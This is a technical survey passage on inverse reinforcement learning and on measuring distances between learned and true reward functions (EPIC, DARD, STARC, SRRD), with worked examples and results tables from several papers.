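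A more cautious option is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue for this because picking an arbitrary consistent reward gives no guarantee and no estimate of the possible loss. Suppose L is unreachable, and we know only that the demonstrator preferred L and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Going to either R or U could lose up to 18, but tossing a coin between them could lose at most 9, so the coin toss is the cautious choice. Under the true reward it loses 3.6. Averaging doesn't help here, because R and U have the same average reward by symmetry. No rule for choosing among the consistent rewards can recover a preference that the demonstrations don't reveal. But the cautious approach includes calculating the worst-case loss, and here the 9 is a sign that the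 user should collect more data. The centroid paper points out that this approach can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the ambiguity by convention, fixing the reward of one action in every state, then study the remaining estimation error. The usual approach is to estimate the reward in the first world and then plan with it in the second. They instead solve the equations for both worlds together, which largely prevents errors in fitting the first world's equations from carrying over into the second's. This doesn't remove the error from limited data about either world.

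They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, fixing the reward for giving no treatment. The second world had different transition probabilities, a different discount factor and a different bonus for randomness. With 2,500 episodes from the first world and 25,000 from the second, the results in one setting were:

| Method | Regret | Squared error of state values | Squared error of reward |
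|---|---|---|---|
| One world, then the other | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Both together | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Both together, as a correction to the first method | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

Solving the equations together reduced the error in the values by 92% but the regret by less than 2%. The last method tied for the lowest regret even though its reward error was almost four times that of the second method. Scale and shaping can't explain these errors, because the convention fixes the reward. So even a test in a new world can almost completely miss large differences between learned rewards.

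### Changes that the tester didn't think of

Instead of choosing more carefully among the consistent rewards, one can rule more of them out with demonstrations from well-chosen worlds, as Villin and colleagues do. In one experiment, they generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten worlds, and took the largest loss over 1,000 unseen worlds. In one version, the ten worlds all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other, some were much more distinctive than others. These are four of the eight methods, with losses multiplied by 100:

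| Source of demonstrations | Evenly diverse worlds | Unevenly diverse worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds chosen to be informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each world in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One world, copying actions only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing the worlds made little difference when they were evenly diverse, but reduced the worst loss by about a third when they weren't. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one world did worse in unseen worlds than a policy that copied the expert's actions. This is evidence against the view that rewards transfer better than policies.

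Demonstrations can be most informative in worlds where the task is impossible. From a set of 100 mazes, the method often selected demonstration mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable cell was better than any other.

Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in any new world. The bound has two parts, the first of which shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new world but don't affect the expert's behaviour in any of the training worlds, so more demonstrations from those worlds can't reduce it.

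Transfer tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the changes the tester thought of. Levine and colleagues moved the objects and the traffic but kept the rules of movement. Villin and colleagues' 1,000 unseen worlds had new transition probabilities but the same states and actions. In the L/R/U example, the reward that swaps R and U passes if the tester removes R or U, and fails only if the tester removes L. If a program generates the worlds, a large enough sample will reveal the error only if the program sometimes removes L.

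## How does the EPIC distance compare rewards without computing a policy?

A transfer test needs a new policy for every new world and can still miss the one change that matters. Comparing the reward functions directly could avoid both problems, but the most obvious comparison, the reward loss, works badly. In the two-room example, shaping made a perfect reward look worse than a useless one. A difference in scale can do the same, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*.

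In the L/R/U example, the true rewards of the start state, L, R and U are 0, 1, 0.8 and 0. A learned reward that multiplies them all by 100 ranks policies the same way, but its Euclidean distance from the true reward is 127. One that multiplies them by −0.01 reverses the ranking, so the agent heads for U, but its distance is only 1.3. Opposite rewards can also be arbitrarily close. For example, 0.01 and −0.01 times the true reward are 0.026 apart.

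One repair is to take all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by shaping and positive scaling, and measure the distance from the nearest of these to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues use this as a baseline. They divide the result by the same distance for the zero reward, so that the scale of the true reward doesn't matter. (Searching over equivalents of both rewards would always give zero, because scaling can shrink both towards zero.) But swapping the two rewards can change the result, which in one small example is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. In large tasks, the search is also only approximate.

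### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues' main proposal is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Instead of searching, it converts each reward function into a standard representative of all the versions that differ from it by shaping. This step is called canonicalisation. The user chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, and the canonical version of R is

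C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ],

where S and S' are independent draws from the state distribution and A is a draw from the action distribution. The formula is easier to read with some shorthand. Let m(s) = E[R(s, A, S')] be the average reward for leaving state s, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

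Canonicalisation therefore adds a shaping term to R, with m as the potential, and a constant. In their slides on the method, Gleave and colleagues describe the result as the version of R for which the mean reward leaving any state is zero.

To see why any earlier shaping drops out, shape R with a potential Φ, and write Φ̄ for the average potential. The reward for a transition rises by γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s rises by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), and the overall average rises by γΦ̄ − Φ̄. Putting these into the formula, the canonical reward changes by

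γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(γΦ̄ − Φ(s')) − (γΦ̄ − Φ(s)) − γ(γΦ̄ − Φ̄) = 0.

The terms in Φ(s') cancel, as do the terms in Φ(s), and so do the four terms in Φ̄.

Here is the calculation for the two rooms, with both rooms equally likely, γ = 0.9, and rewards that depend only on the rooms before and after the move:

| Transition | True reward | A | B | Canonical true reward | Canonical A | Canonical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
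| Stay in the left room | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| Cross from left to right | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| Stay in the right room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cross from right to left | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

A is a shaped version of the true reward and has the same canonical form. B, which makes the agent stay on the left, has a very different one.

Broad state and action distributions make canonicalisation less sensitive to isolated errors. With nine equally likely states, five equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, an error in the reward for one transition changes the correction added to any transition by at most about 2.5% of the error.

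### Measuring the distance

EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a distribution of transitions that the user also chooses. If ρ is their Pearson correlation over this distribution, the EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated canonical rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Canonicalizing removes shaping, and positive scaling doesn't affect a correlation, so neither changes the distance. With all four transitions equally likely, A is at distance 0 from the true reward and B is at 0.91. The all-zero reward has no score because correlation with a constant is undefined.

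EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property when the true reward is hard to evaluate. A benchmark's creators can fit a proxy that is easier to evaluate once and check that it is within a small distance ε of the true reward. Anyone who then compares a learned reward with the proxy will underestimate the learned reward's distance from the true reward by at most ε.

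When the reward depends only on the current state, m(s) equals R(s), and the canonical reward simplifies to γ(R(s') − m̄). The distance then depends only on the correlation between the two rewards at the next state, s'. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score predicted rewards against true ones, averaging the distance over trajectories.

The shortcut makes the L/R/U example easy to compute. If the agent is equally likely to enter any of the four states, a reward that swaps L and R is at distance 0.16 from the true reward, and one that swaps R and U is at 0.62. Policy loss in the original world ranks them in the opposite order, with 1.8 for the first and 0 for the second. EPIC counts the swap of R and U even though the agent never has to choose between them while L is available. The distance for that swap is larger because R and U differ in reward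 by 0.8, while L and R differ by 0.2.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the same strength with four rewards for a 3 × 3 gridworld. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, look different when plotted, but Dense is a shaped and rescaled version of Sparse, so their EPIC distance is 0. The other two, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if moves always succeed. If the agent often slips, the optimal policy for Cliff is to leave the middle row and move along the top, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4 for falling into the cliff. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, even though the coverage distribution included only moves that succeed. A rollout test without slipping could make them wrongly appear equivalent.

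### How much regret does a given distance allow?

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the optimal policy for the learned reward, its regret under the true reward R is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the behaviour of two policies, the optimal one for R and the optimal one for the learned reward. At every time step, each policy's probability of making any given transition must be at most K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If either policy ever makes a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no K is large enough and the bound gives no guarantee.

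The factor of 16 is the product of two factors of 4. When both canonical rewards are rescaled to have a root mean square of 1, their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is at most 2D. Each policy makes any given transition at most K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution, so switching from one reward to the other changes the policy's value by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). The proof uses this bound twice, which gives 4KD/(1 − γ). Returning to the original units multiplies this by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖.

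The bound is very loose. With 9 states and 5 actions, there are 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 conceivable transitions, including jumps between distant cells. If the coverage distribution is uniform over them, K can be as large as 405, because a policy that reaches a goal and stays there repeats a single transition with certainty. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then

16 × 405 × 100 × ‖R‖D = 648,000 ‖R‖D.

If every reward is 1 or −1, then ‖R‖ is 1 and all values lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. At a distance of 0.27, the bound on the loss is 175,000. The bound is informative only when it is below 200, which requires a distance below about 0.0003, or a correlation of at least 0.9999998.

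The regret bound is loose mostly because K has to cover the case where all the error is in the one transition that the agent repeats forever. Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving implausible transitions out of the coverage distribution, which lowers K. If only 45 transitions are possible and equally likely, K is at most 45. But Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail if the coverage distribution doesn't match the distributions used for canonicalisation. The proof of the regret bound assumes that they match, so one can't simply substitute the smaller K.

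In practice, the limiting case is more useful than the number. As the EPIC distance approaches zero, so does the regret, whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the coverage condition holds. A transfer test can't guarantee this. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous tasks with rewards that don't change too abruptly.

A large EPIC distance doesn't imply any regret. For example, in a world where the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, every policy has the same value, so regret is zero for every learned reward. No distance that ignores the transition probabilities can avoid this problem. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC lacks a bound on normalised regret.

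### Speed, and a simpler baseline

In large tasks, researchers estimate EPIC from samples. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five hand-written rewards for PointMass, a task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and gave 95% intervals no wider than 0.023. A more precise version with 30 random seeds took just under two hours. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training policies for the five rewards, with three seeds each, would have taken about four hours. The search for the nearest equivalent reward took more than eight hours, and its widest interval was 0.32, too wide to be useful for a distance between 0 and 1.

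A simpler baseline is episode return correlation, which is the Pearson distance between the total discounted rewards of complete recorded episodes under the two reward functions. This resembles the way Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare rankings of trajectories. If all the episodes start in the same state and are long enough, shaping changes all the totals by practically the same amount, so it barely affects the correlation.

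If the starting state varies, shaping can greatly change the correlation between episode returns. For example, if episodes begin in one of two states and one of them has a very large potential under both rewards, the returns depend almost entirely on the starting state. The correlation then approaches 1, however different the original rewards were. If the two potentials are large but have opposite signs, it approaches −1. In PointMass, where the starting state is random, the distance based on episode return correlation was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards. The nearest-equivalent search gave 0.58 for a similar pair because of approximation error. EPIC's estimates for equivalent pairs were below 0.001.

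Still, episode returns can contain information that EPIC misses. For a simulated hopping robot, the EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflip reward was about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. Episode return correlation gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of movement. Gleave and colleagues consider episode return correlation attractive in some circumstances because it is easy to implement, but advise against relying on it alone.

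### The PointMaze experiment

To test whether EPIC predicts how well a learned reward works, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, in which the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, always from synthetic data based on the true reward:

- **Regression** fits a neural network directly to the true rewards of sampled transitions.
- **Preference comparison** learns from choices between pairs of short trajectories.
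- **Adversarial IRL** learns from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. One version's reward depends only on the state, and the other's also depends on the action.

They designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" computes each distance with three coverage distributions: transitions from a policy that moves at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. It then trains new policies on each reward, with nine seeds, and measures their average true return. It does this in the original maze and in one where the wall has moved so that a policy from the original maze runs straight into it.

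| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparison | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
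| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The EPIC distances clearly separate the two learned rewards that work from the two that don't, even in the changed maze. The four learned rewards rank in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and each reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two. The baselines depend much more on coverage. With the random policy's transitions, the state-only adversarial reward is 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is by the nearest-equivalent search, and 22 times as far by episode return correlation. With the expert's transitions, these ratios fall to 2 and 1.5.

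This is good evidence that EPIC can distinguish a useful reward from a useless one, but weaker evidence that it can rank rewards of similar quality. The regression reward is closer to the true reward than the preference reward is under every coverage distribution, but the preference reward produced better policies in the changed maze. The 95% intervals for average return don't overlap (−6.83 to −5.63 for regression, −5.22 to −4.88 for preference comparison). The preference reward even produced better policies than the true reward, which can only happen if training on the true reward falls short of the optimum. Differences this small may therefore reflect how easy a reward is to optimise more than how accurate it is.

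Gleave and colleagues also tracked the rewards during learning and found that EPIC distance and regret moved closely together. These measurements add many more comparisons, although all come from the same maze.

Researchers still use EPIC as a score. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process both images and text, as reward functions. Fine-tuning lowered their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment. The paper presents this as a sign that the rewards themselves improved, and that the policies weren't just benefiting from incidental shaping. EPIC is a sensible choice for testing this because it is designed to ignore shaping.

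### Why the adversarial IRL rewards failed

Adversarial IRL trains a reward to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a policy, the generator, while training the generator to maximize that reward. In the original maze, the generators' returns were −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the other, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The adversarial methods even had an advantage, because the researchers ran each with five seeds and kept the one with the highest true return.

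The cause is probably the same as in the failures McKinney and colleagues studied. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the generator's own transitions but not for those of a new policy. Early in training, the generator had moved more or less at random, but nothing kept the reward accurate in the places it later stopped visiting.

Even with the expert's transitions as coverage, the two rewards are 0.52 and 0.93 from the true one, so they don't seem to be accurate along the expert's route either. A trained generator may need only enough reward signal to keep it on course. Canonicalisation could also account for part of the distance, because it averages over jumps between states that are never adjacent in the data, and a neural network could assign those jumps almost any reward.

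### When the coverage is wrong

Mirage shows how an EPIC score can mislead. The mirage state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely gets there, and the expert is even less likely to, because the state isn't near the best route to the goal. Mirage and the true reward are identical on almost all of the transitions these two policies make. Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.017 with random coverage, smaller than that of any learned reward, and practically zero with expert coverage. Yet policies trained on Mirage do about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward.

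The mixture reveals the problem because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal, sometimes to the mirage. The distance rises to 0.397. Any method that uses only a reward function's outputs has the same limitation. The rollout method, for example, would miss the mirage if the policy never reached it during training.

In their slides, Gleave and colleagues give a rule of thumb that EPIC overestimates similarity when coverage is narrow and underestimates it when coverage is broad. Mirage fits the first half of the rule, but another of their tests doesn't. They confined a random policy to a tiny square some distance from the goal and used its transitions as coverage. The regression reward, which trains good policies, then had a distance of 0.705 from the true reward, about the same as an unrelated reward and more than the worst adversarial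 one. The true reward probably varies little inside the square, so small errors can dominate the correlation. This was one of four deliberately bad coverage distributions they tried, two of which changed EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards. The other, from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal, reversed the order of the two adversarial rewards.

A coverage distribution that is too broad includes transitions that can't happen. When Gleave and colleagues drew states and next states independently from a normal distribution, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.398. Canonicalisation needs rewards for impossible transitions even when the coverage distribution leaves them out. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

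With recorded data, the rewards of most transitions may be unknown. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 gridworld. There are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between its 100 cells, but an agent that moves one step at a time can make fewer than 400. They show that if S and S' have different distributions, canonicalisation leaves a remnant of any shaping, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]. On its own, this remnant is harmless, because it is the same for every transition and adding a constant does not change a correlation. But if the averages can use only recorded transitions, the average for each cell covers a different set of next cells. The remnant then varies between transitions, and two equivalent rewards can end up at a distance above zero.

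## Which reward distances track regret best?

EPIC's canonicalisation needs rewards for impossible jumps between states, where a learned reward is unreliable. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the environment's transition probabilities to avoid most of these jumps.

### DARD

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, transforms a reward into

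C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'') ].

This formula is like EPIC's, but S' is now a state the agent can reach from s by taking a random action A, and S'' is a state it can reach from s'. Shaping still cancels, and the distance is again the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards over a coverage distribution.

Some impossible jumps remain. The last term uses the reward for going from S' to S'', but S'' is a successor of s' and may not be reachable from S'. In the L/R/U example, transforming the reward for moving from the start to R uses the reward for jumping from L to R. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such jumps are short in a physical task, so the learned reward is less likely to be badly wrong.

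They compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, the agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. These are some of the results, with coverage from a random policy:

| Task | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Correct, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
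| Bouncing Balls | Preference comparison | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Correct, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preference comparison | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC places the regression reward almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, even though the regression reward trains good policies. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks the learned rewards correctly in both tasks, but its distances in Reacher, 0.050 and 0.064, differ little even though one reward works and the other mostly fails.

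Impossible transitions do seem to cause EPIC's trouble. When the researchers trained the regression reward on randomly paired states, like those EPIC uses, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014. However, they had designed the inputs for that task to expose this problem. One input was the squared distance between s and s', which is far outside its normal range when a transition moves the agent impossibly far.

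DARD is less general than EPIC, though, because it assumes that the transition probabilities will stay roughly the same, while EPIC makes no assumption about them. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in a robot task with short time steps and a reward for being near the goal. Subtracting the neighbours' rewards then leaves little except the noise in the learned reward.

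### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transformation generally doesn't produce a shaped version of the original reward, because its last term depends on s and s' together. Nor did Wulfe and colleagues prove a bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, which one computes in three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution.
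2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size, according to some norm. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two results.

Redistribution means changing the rewards for an action's outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. An impossible outcome has probability zero, so any change to its reward counts as redistribution. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping, not redistribution.

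The main example of a STARC canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Choose any policy π, use it for both rewards, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S') ],

where S' is the next state after taking action a in state s. Averaging over S' removes redistribution, and the value terms remove shaping. The reward and the discounted next value add up to Q^π(s, a), the value of taking action a once and following π afterwards. So c(R) is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), known as the advantage function of π. It gives the gain from choosing a instead of letting π choose.

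In the L/R/U example, let π choose each action with equal probability. Under the true reward, the three actions have values 9, 7.2 and 0, with a mean of 5.4. Subtracting the mean gives the advantages:

| Reward | L | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.6 | 1.8 | −5.4 |
| L and R swapped | 1.8 | 3.6 | −5.4 |
| R and U swapped | 3.6 | −5.4 | 1.8 |

The absorbing states offer no choice, so their advantages are zero. Each row has a Euclidean norm of 6.73. Dividing each row by this norm puts the reward that swaps L and R at distance 0.38 from the true reward, and the one that swaps R and U at distance 1.51. The largest possible distance is 2, for opposite rewards, and the all-zero reward is at distance 1.

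The STARC distances, like the EPIC distances, put the two rewards in the opposite order to their policy losses, 1.8 and 0. Policy loss depends only on which action ranks highest under the learned reward. The STARC distance depends on every action, and the reward that swaps R and U is badly wrong about two of them.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues justify this by considering suboptimal policies as well as optimal ones. Suppose training on the learned reward moves an agent from policy π₁ to policy π₂, which is at least as good according to the learned reward. The worst-case normalised regret is the largest loss of true reward that such a change can cause, as a share of the true reward's range.

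With R and U swapped, let π₁ go to L 80% of the time and to R otherwise. Its true value is 8.64. Its value under the learned reward is 7.2, the same as for always going to U. Training could therefore start at π₁ and end at U, whose true value is 0. That loses 8.64, which is 0.96 of the range of 9. With L and R swapped, the worst case starts with always going to L and ends with going to R 80% of the time and to U otherwise, which loses 0.36 of the range.

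Here are the distances for these two rewards and two others:

| Learned reward for L, R, U | Policy loss | Worst-case normalised regret | STARC | DARD | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1, 0 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1, 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1, 0, 1.01 | 9 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| −1, −0.8, 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the learned reward for U from 0.8 to 1.01 moves the policy loss from its minimum to its maximum, but hardly changes any of the distances. The policy loss is more relevant to someone who will compute the exact optimal policy for one known world. The worst case is more relevant if training may stop early or start from an existing policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

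(DARD is exactly half of STARC here because the choice leads straight to absorbing states, where value is proportional to reward. This isn't true in general.)

Write J₁ and J₂ for the value of a policy under the true and learned rewards. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant κ such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ κ · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant λ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

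J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ λ · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each gives every policy the same expected return. A small value of a sound distance guarantees low worst-case regret, while a large value of a complete distance guarantees that some change of policy would lose a lot of reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. A policy's value is its expected discounted visits multiplied by the rewards, so comparisons between policies depend only on differences between achievable patterns of visits. STARC in effect discards the parts of each reward that don't affect these comparisons, then measures the angle between what remains.

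They also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve much on STARC. The constants can still matter in practice. In the table above, the worst-case regret is 0.95 times the STARC distance in the first row and 0.5 times in the last.

### Why EPIC has neither property

In the L/R/U example, the EPIC distance between the true reward and its negative is 1. If we add 100 to both rewards for jumping from L to R, which can't happen, the agent that follows the negative reward still goes to U and has a normalised regret of 1. But the shared 100 dominates both canonical rewards, so the EPIC distance falls to 0.016 if all 16 pairs of states are equally likely. Adding a larger number would bring the distance as close to zero as we like, so no constant κ is large enough.

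This is consistent with the regret bound proved by Gleave and colleagues, which is proportional to ‖R‖, the typical size of the true reward. The reward of 100 on the impossible jump raises ‖R‖ from 0.64 to about 25. Doubling that reward would roughly halve the distance and double ‖R‖, leaving the bound about the same. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be judged against the range of achievable values, since ‖R‖ can be very large even when that range is very small.

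EPIC isn't complete either. Adding the extra 100 to the true reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.48. DARD can have the same problem because it doesn't remove every impossible jump, but the extra 100 has no effect on VAL.

EPIC's result is defensible because EPIC was designed to cover all worlds at once, and these two rewards would differ in a world where the agent could jump from L to R. STARC is the better choice for a known world, including a new one whose transition probabilities are available, but it does not detect errors that would matter only if those probabilities changed.

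### Correlation with regret in random worlds

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to only a few states. They generated several random rewards for each MDP, giving 49,152 pairs in total, and calculated how well each measure correlated with regret:

| Canonicalisation | Norm and distance | Correlation with regret |
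|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Euclidean | 0.778 |
| DARD | Euclidean | 0.782 |
| VAL | Euclidean | 0.856 |
| VAL | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation for 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular combination. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL. The other two used a version that removes shaping but not redistribution. This version did as well as VAL when the norm gave improbable transitions less weight, which suggests much of the benefit comes from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen.

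The norm can matter more than the canonicalisation. Keeping EPIC's canonicalisation but normalising and comparing rewards by their largest entries, with weights in the normalising step, lowered the correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052.

The experiment measures regret only for optimal policies, so its regret is closer to policy loss than to the worst case in the theorems. VAL's success is therefore more useful for predicting policy loss, but the theorems don't fully explain it. Even the best correlation in the table, 0.873, leaves about a quarter of the variance in regret unexplained.

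The design also put EPIC at a disadvantage by giving every pair of states equal weight, although most of the transitions were impossible. Random rewards also aren't much like the output of a good IRL method. A measure that distinguishes similar rewards from unrelated ones across thousands of random pairs may still not show which of two nearly correct rewards is better.

### Larger tasks

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances as particularly suitable when a dataset already contains the true rewards, because they avoid training a policy. This advantage is smaller for VAL, which requires the value function of π. In a small MDP, researchers can compute that function by solving one system of linear equations, but in a large one they have to estimate it, for example with a neural network. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this estimation can take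 about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues think it takes little computation, since π stays fixed and one only needs to sample transitions.

Accuracy is another problem. Skalse and colleagues estimated the VAL distance between the true reward for Reacher and four hand-written alternatives:

| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
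| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Adds a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think that sampling noise inflates the small distances, because the calculation adds up absolute values and errors can't cancel. They don't consider this a fundamental problem for ranking rewards, but it makes it hard to judge whether a single learned reward is acceptable, since a perfect one could score 0.90.

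Nyanhongo and colleagues developed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for recorded data. It starts from DARD's separate averages for s and s' and adds terms that cancel the leftover shaping. Most of the averages use only transitions that follow from the states in question, so recorded data is more likely to contain them. In one simulation, they shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and canonicalised the same transition each time, which should always give the same result. With EPIC, the standard deviation of the results was 0 when the data contained every transition, 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. The results varied less with DARD and SRRD.

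SRRD comes with an upper bound on regret, but the researchers' final experiment tested how well reward distances identify which agent's behaviour a reward was learned from. SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD. This is useful for classifying behaviour, but a distance can distinguish agents by differences in their rewards that don't affect regret.

The results are much less encouraging in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies systems where a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises the code. The paper measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own, with ten seeds on each of 14 robot tasks. The average distances were between about 0.2 and 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards, so EPIC did distinguish the written rewards from random ones. But the rank correlation between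 distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the four movement tasks.

The results probably differ from those on the random MDPs for several reasons. All these rewards had already passed a round of selection, so their distances covered a narrow range. The transitions came from a competent policy, so the distances could miss errors on other transitions, as happened with the Mirage reward. The policies also had limited training, so their regret depended on how easy each reward was to learn from as well as how accurate it was. Good shaping makes a reward easier to learn from, but a distance that ignores shaping doesn't measure this benefit.

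### Comparing rankings of trajectories

The trajectory alignment coefficient compares how two sources rank trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it for cases where a person can say which of two trajectories is better but no true reward is available. It also works for comparing two reward functions. It uses Kendall's tau-b,

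(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ),

where P is the number of pairs that both sources rank in the same order, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, and X and Y are the numbers tied only under the learned reward and only under the reference. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

Positive scaling never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't change it either if all trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. Without this condition, shaping can change the coefficient, just as it can change episode return correlation.

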